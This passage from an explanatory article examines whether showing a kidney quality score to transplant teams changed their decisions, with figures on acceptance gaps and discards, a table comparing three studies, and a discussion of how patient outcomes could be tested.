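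Following the formula more closely improves decisions only if the formula is accurate. In 2024, the transplant network proposed removing race and hepatitis C from it, out of concern that they made some donors' kidneys look worse without making the score more accurate. If that concern is right, teams were adopting an error from the displayed score when their preference for kidneys from Black donors over others with the same score shrank from 4.4 to 3.2 points. ConsultantLive reports that investigators in a 2025 study suggested a more accurate score could help clinicians identify suitable kidneys, though it might not change the overall discard rate.

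### Whether labelling a kidney wastes it

Physicians had worried that a bad score would act as a label and cause usable kidneys to go to waste. A small fall in acceptance would not necessarily waste more kidneys, because each kidney needs only one team to accept it. If each of 100 teams independently has a 5% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. Lowering each team's chance to 4% reduces that only to 98.3%. But if there is time for only ten offers, the same change reduces it from 40% to 34%.

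Stubblefield found no statistically significant increase in the share of donors whose kidneys no team accepted. He estimates that the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles widened by 1.5 points, but plausible values range from a narrowing of 0.5 points to a widening of about 3.5. The result is therefore weak evidence against the labelling effect, and he notes that earlier studies of discards disagree.

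For poorer kidneys in the same range of scores, the display added about two offers to the median number made before a team accepted the kidney or the system stopped offering it. The system often sends offers in blocks of 100 or more, so two extra offers would rarely cause a delay.

### Changed decisions and better ones

| Study | What the screen added | Change in decisions | Evidence about patients |
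|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, 2021 | Predicted wait and risk of death | More agreement and confidence | None, because the offers were simulated |
| Pilot, 2022 | Predicted wait and risk of death | Acceptance of viewed offers rose by 2.9 points | No outcomes reported |
| Natural experiment, 2010–2014 | A score based on facts already shown | The gap between good and poor kidneys widened by 1.56 points | No clear change in discards, and survival not compared |

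The natural experiment is the best evidence that displaying a number changes real decisions, although the change was small. It can't be compared with the pilot's seemingly larger increase, because one figure is a change in the overall acceptance rate and the other is a change in how strongly acceptance depends on quality. A larger effect in the pilot would make sense, though, because its tool supplies new information.

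None of the three studies shows that patients lived longer or spent less time on dialysis. Researchers could test this by giving the tool to randomly chosen programmes and following every patient from their first offer, including those who never received a kidney. Comparing only transplanted patients would miss deaths caused by waiting. It could also make the tool look harmful, because if teams sensibly accepted a larger number of imperfect kidneys, their recipients' transplants would fail sooner.

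The predictions would also need regular updating if the tool worked. The time until a patient's next offer depends on how many kidneys the teams ahead in the queue decline. If those teams accept more, fewer kidneys will reach patients further down, and waits predicted from older records will be too short.
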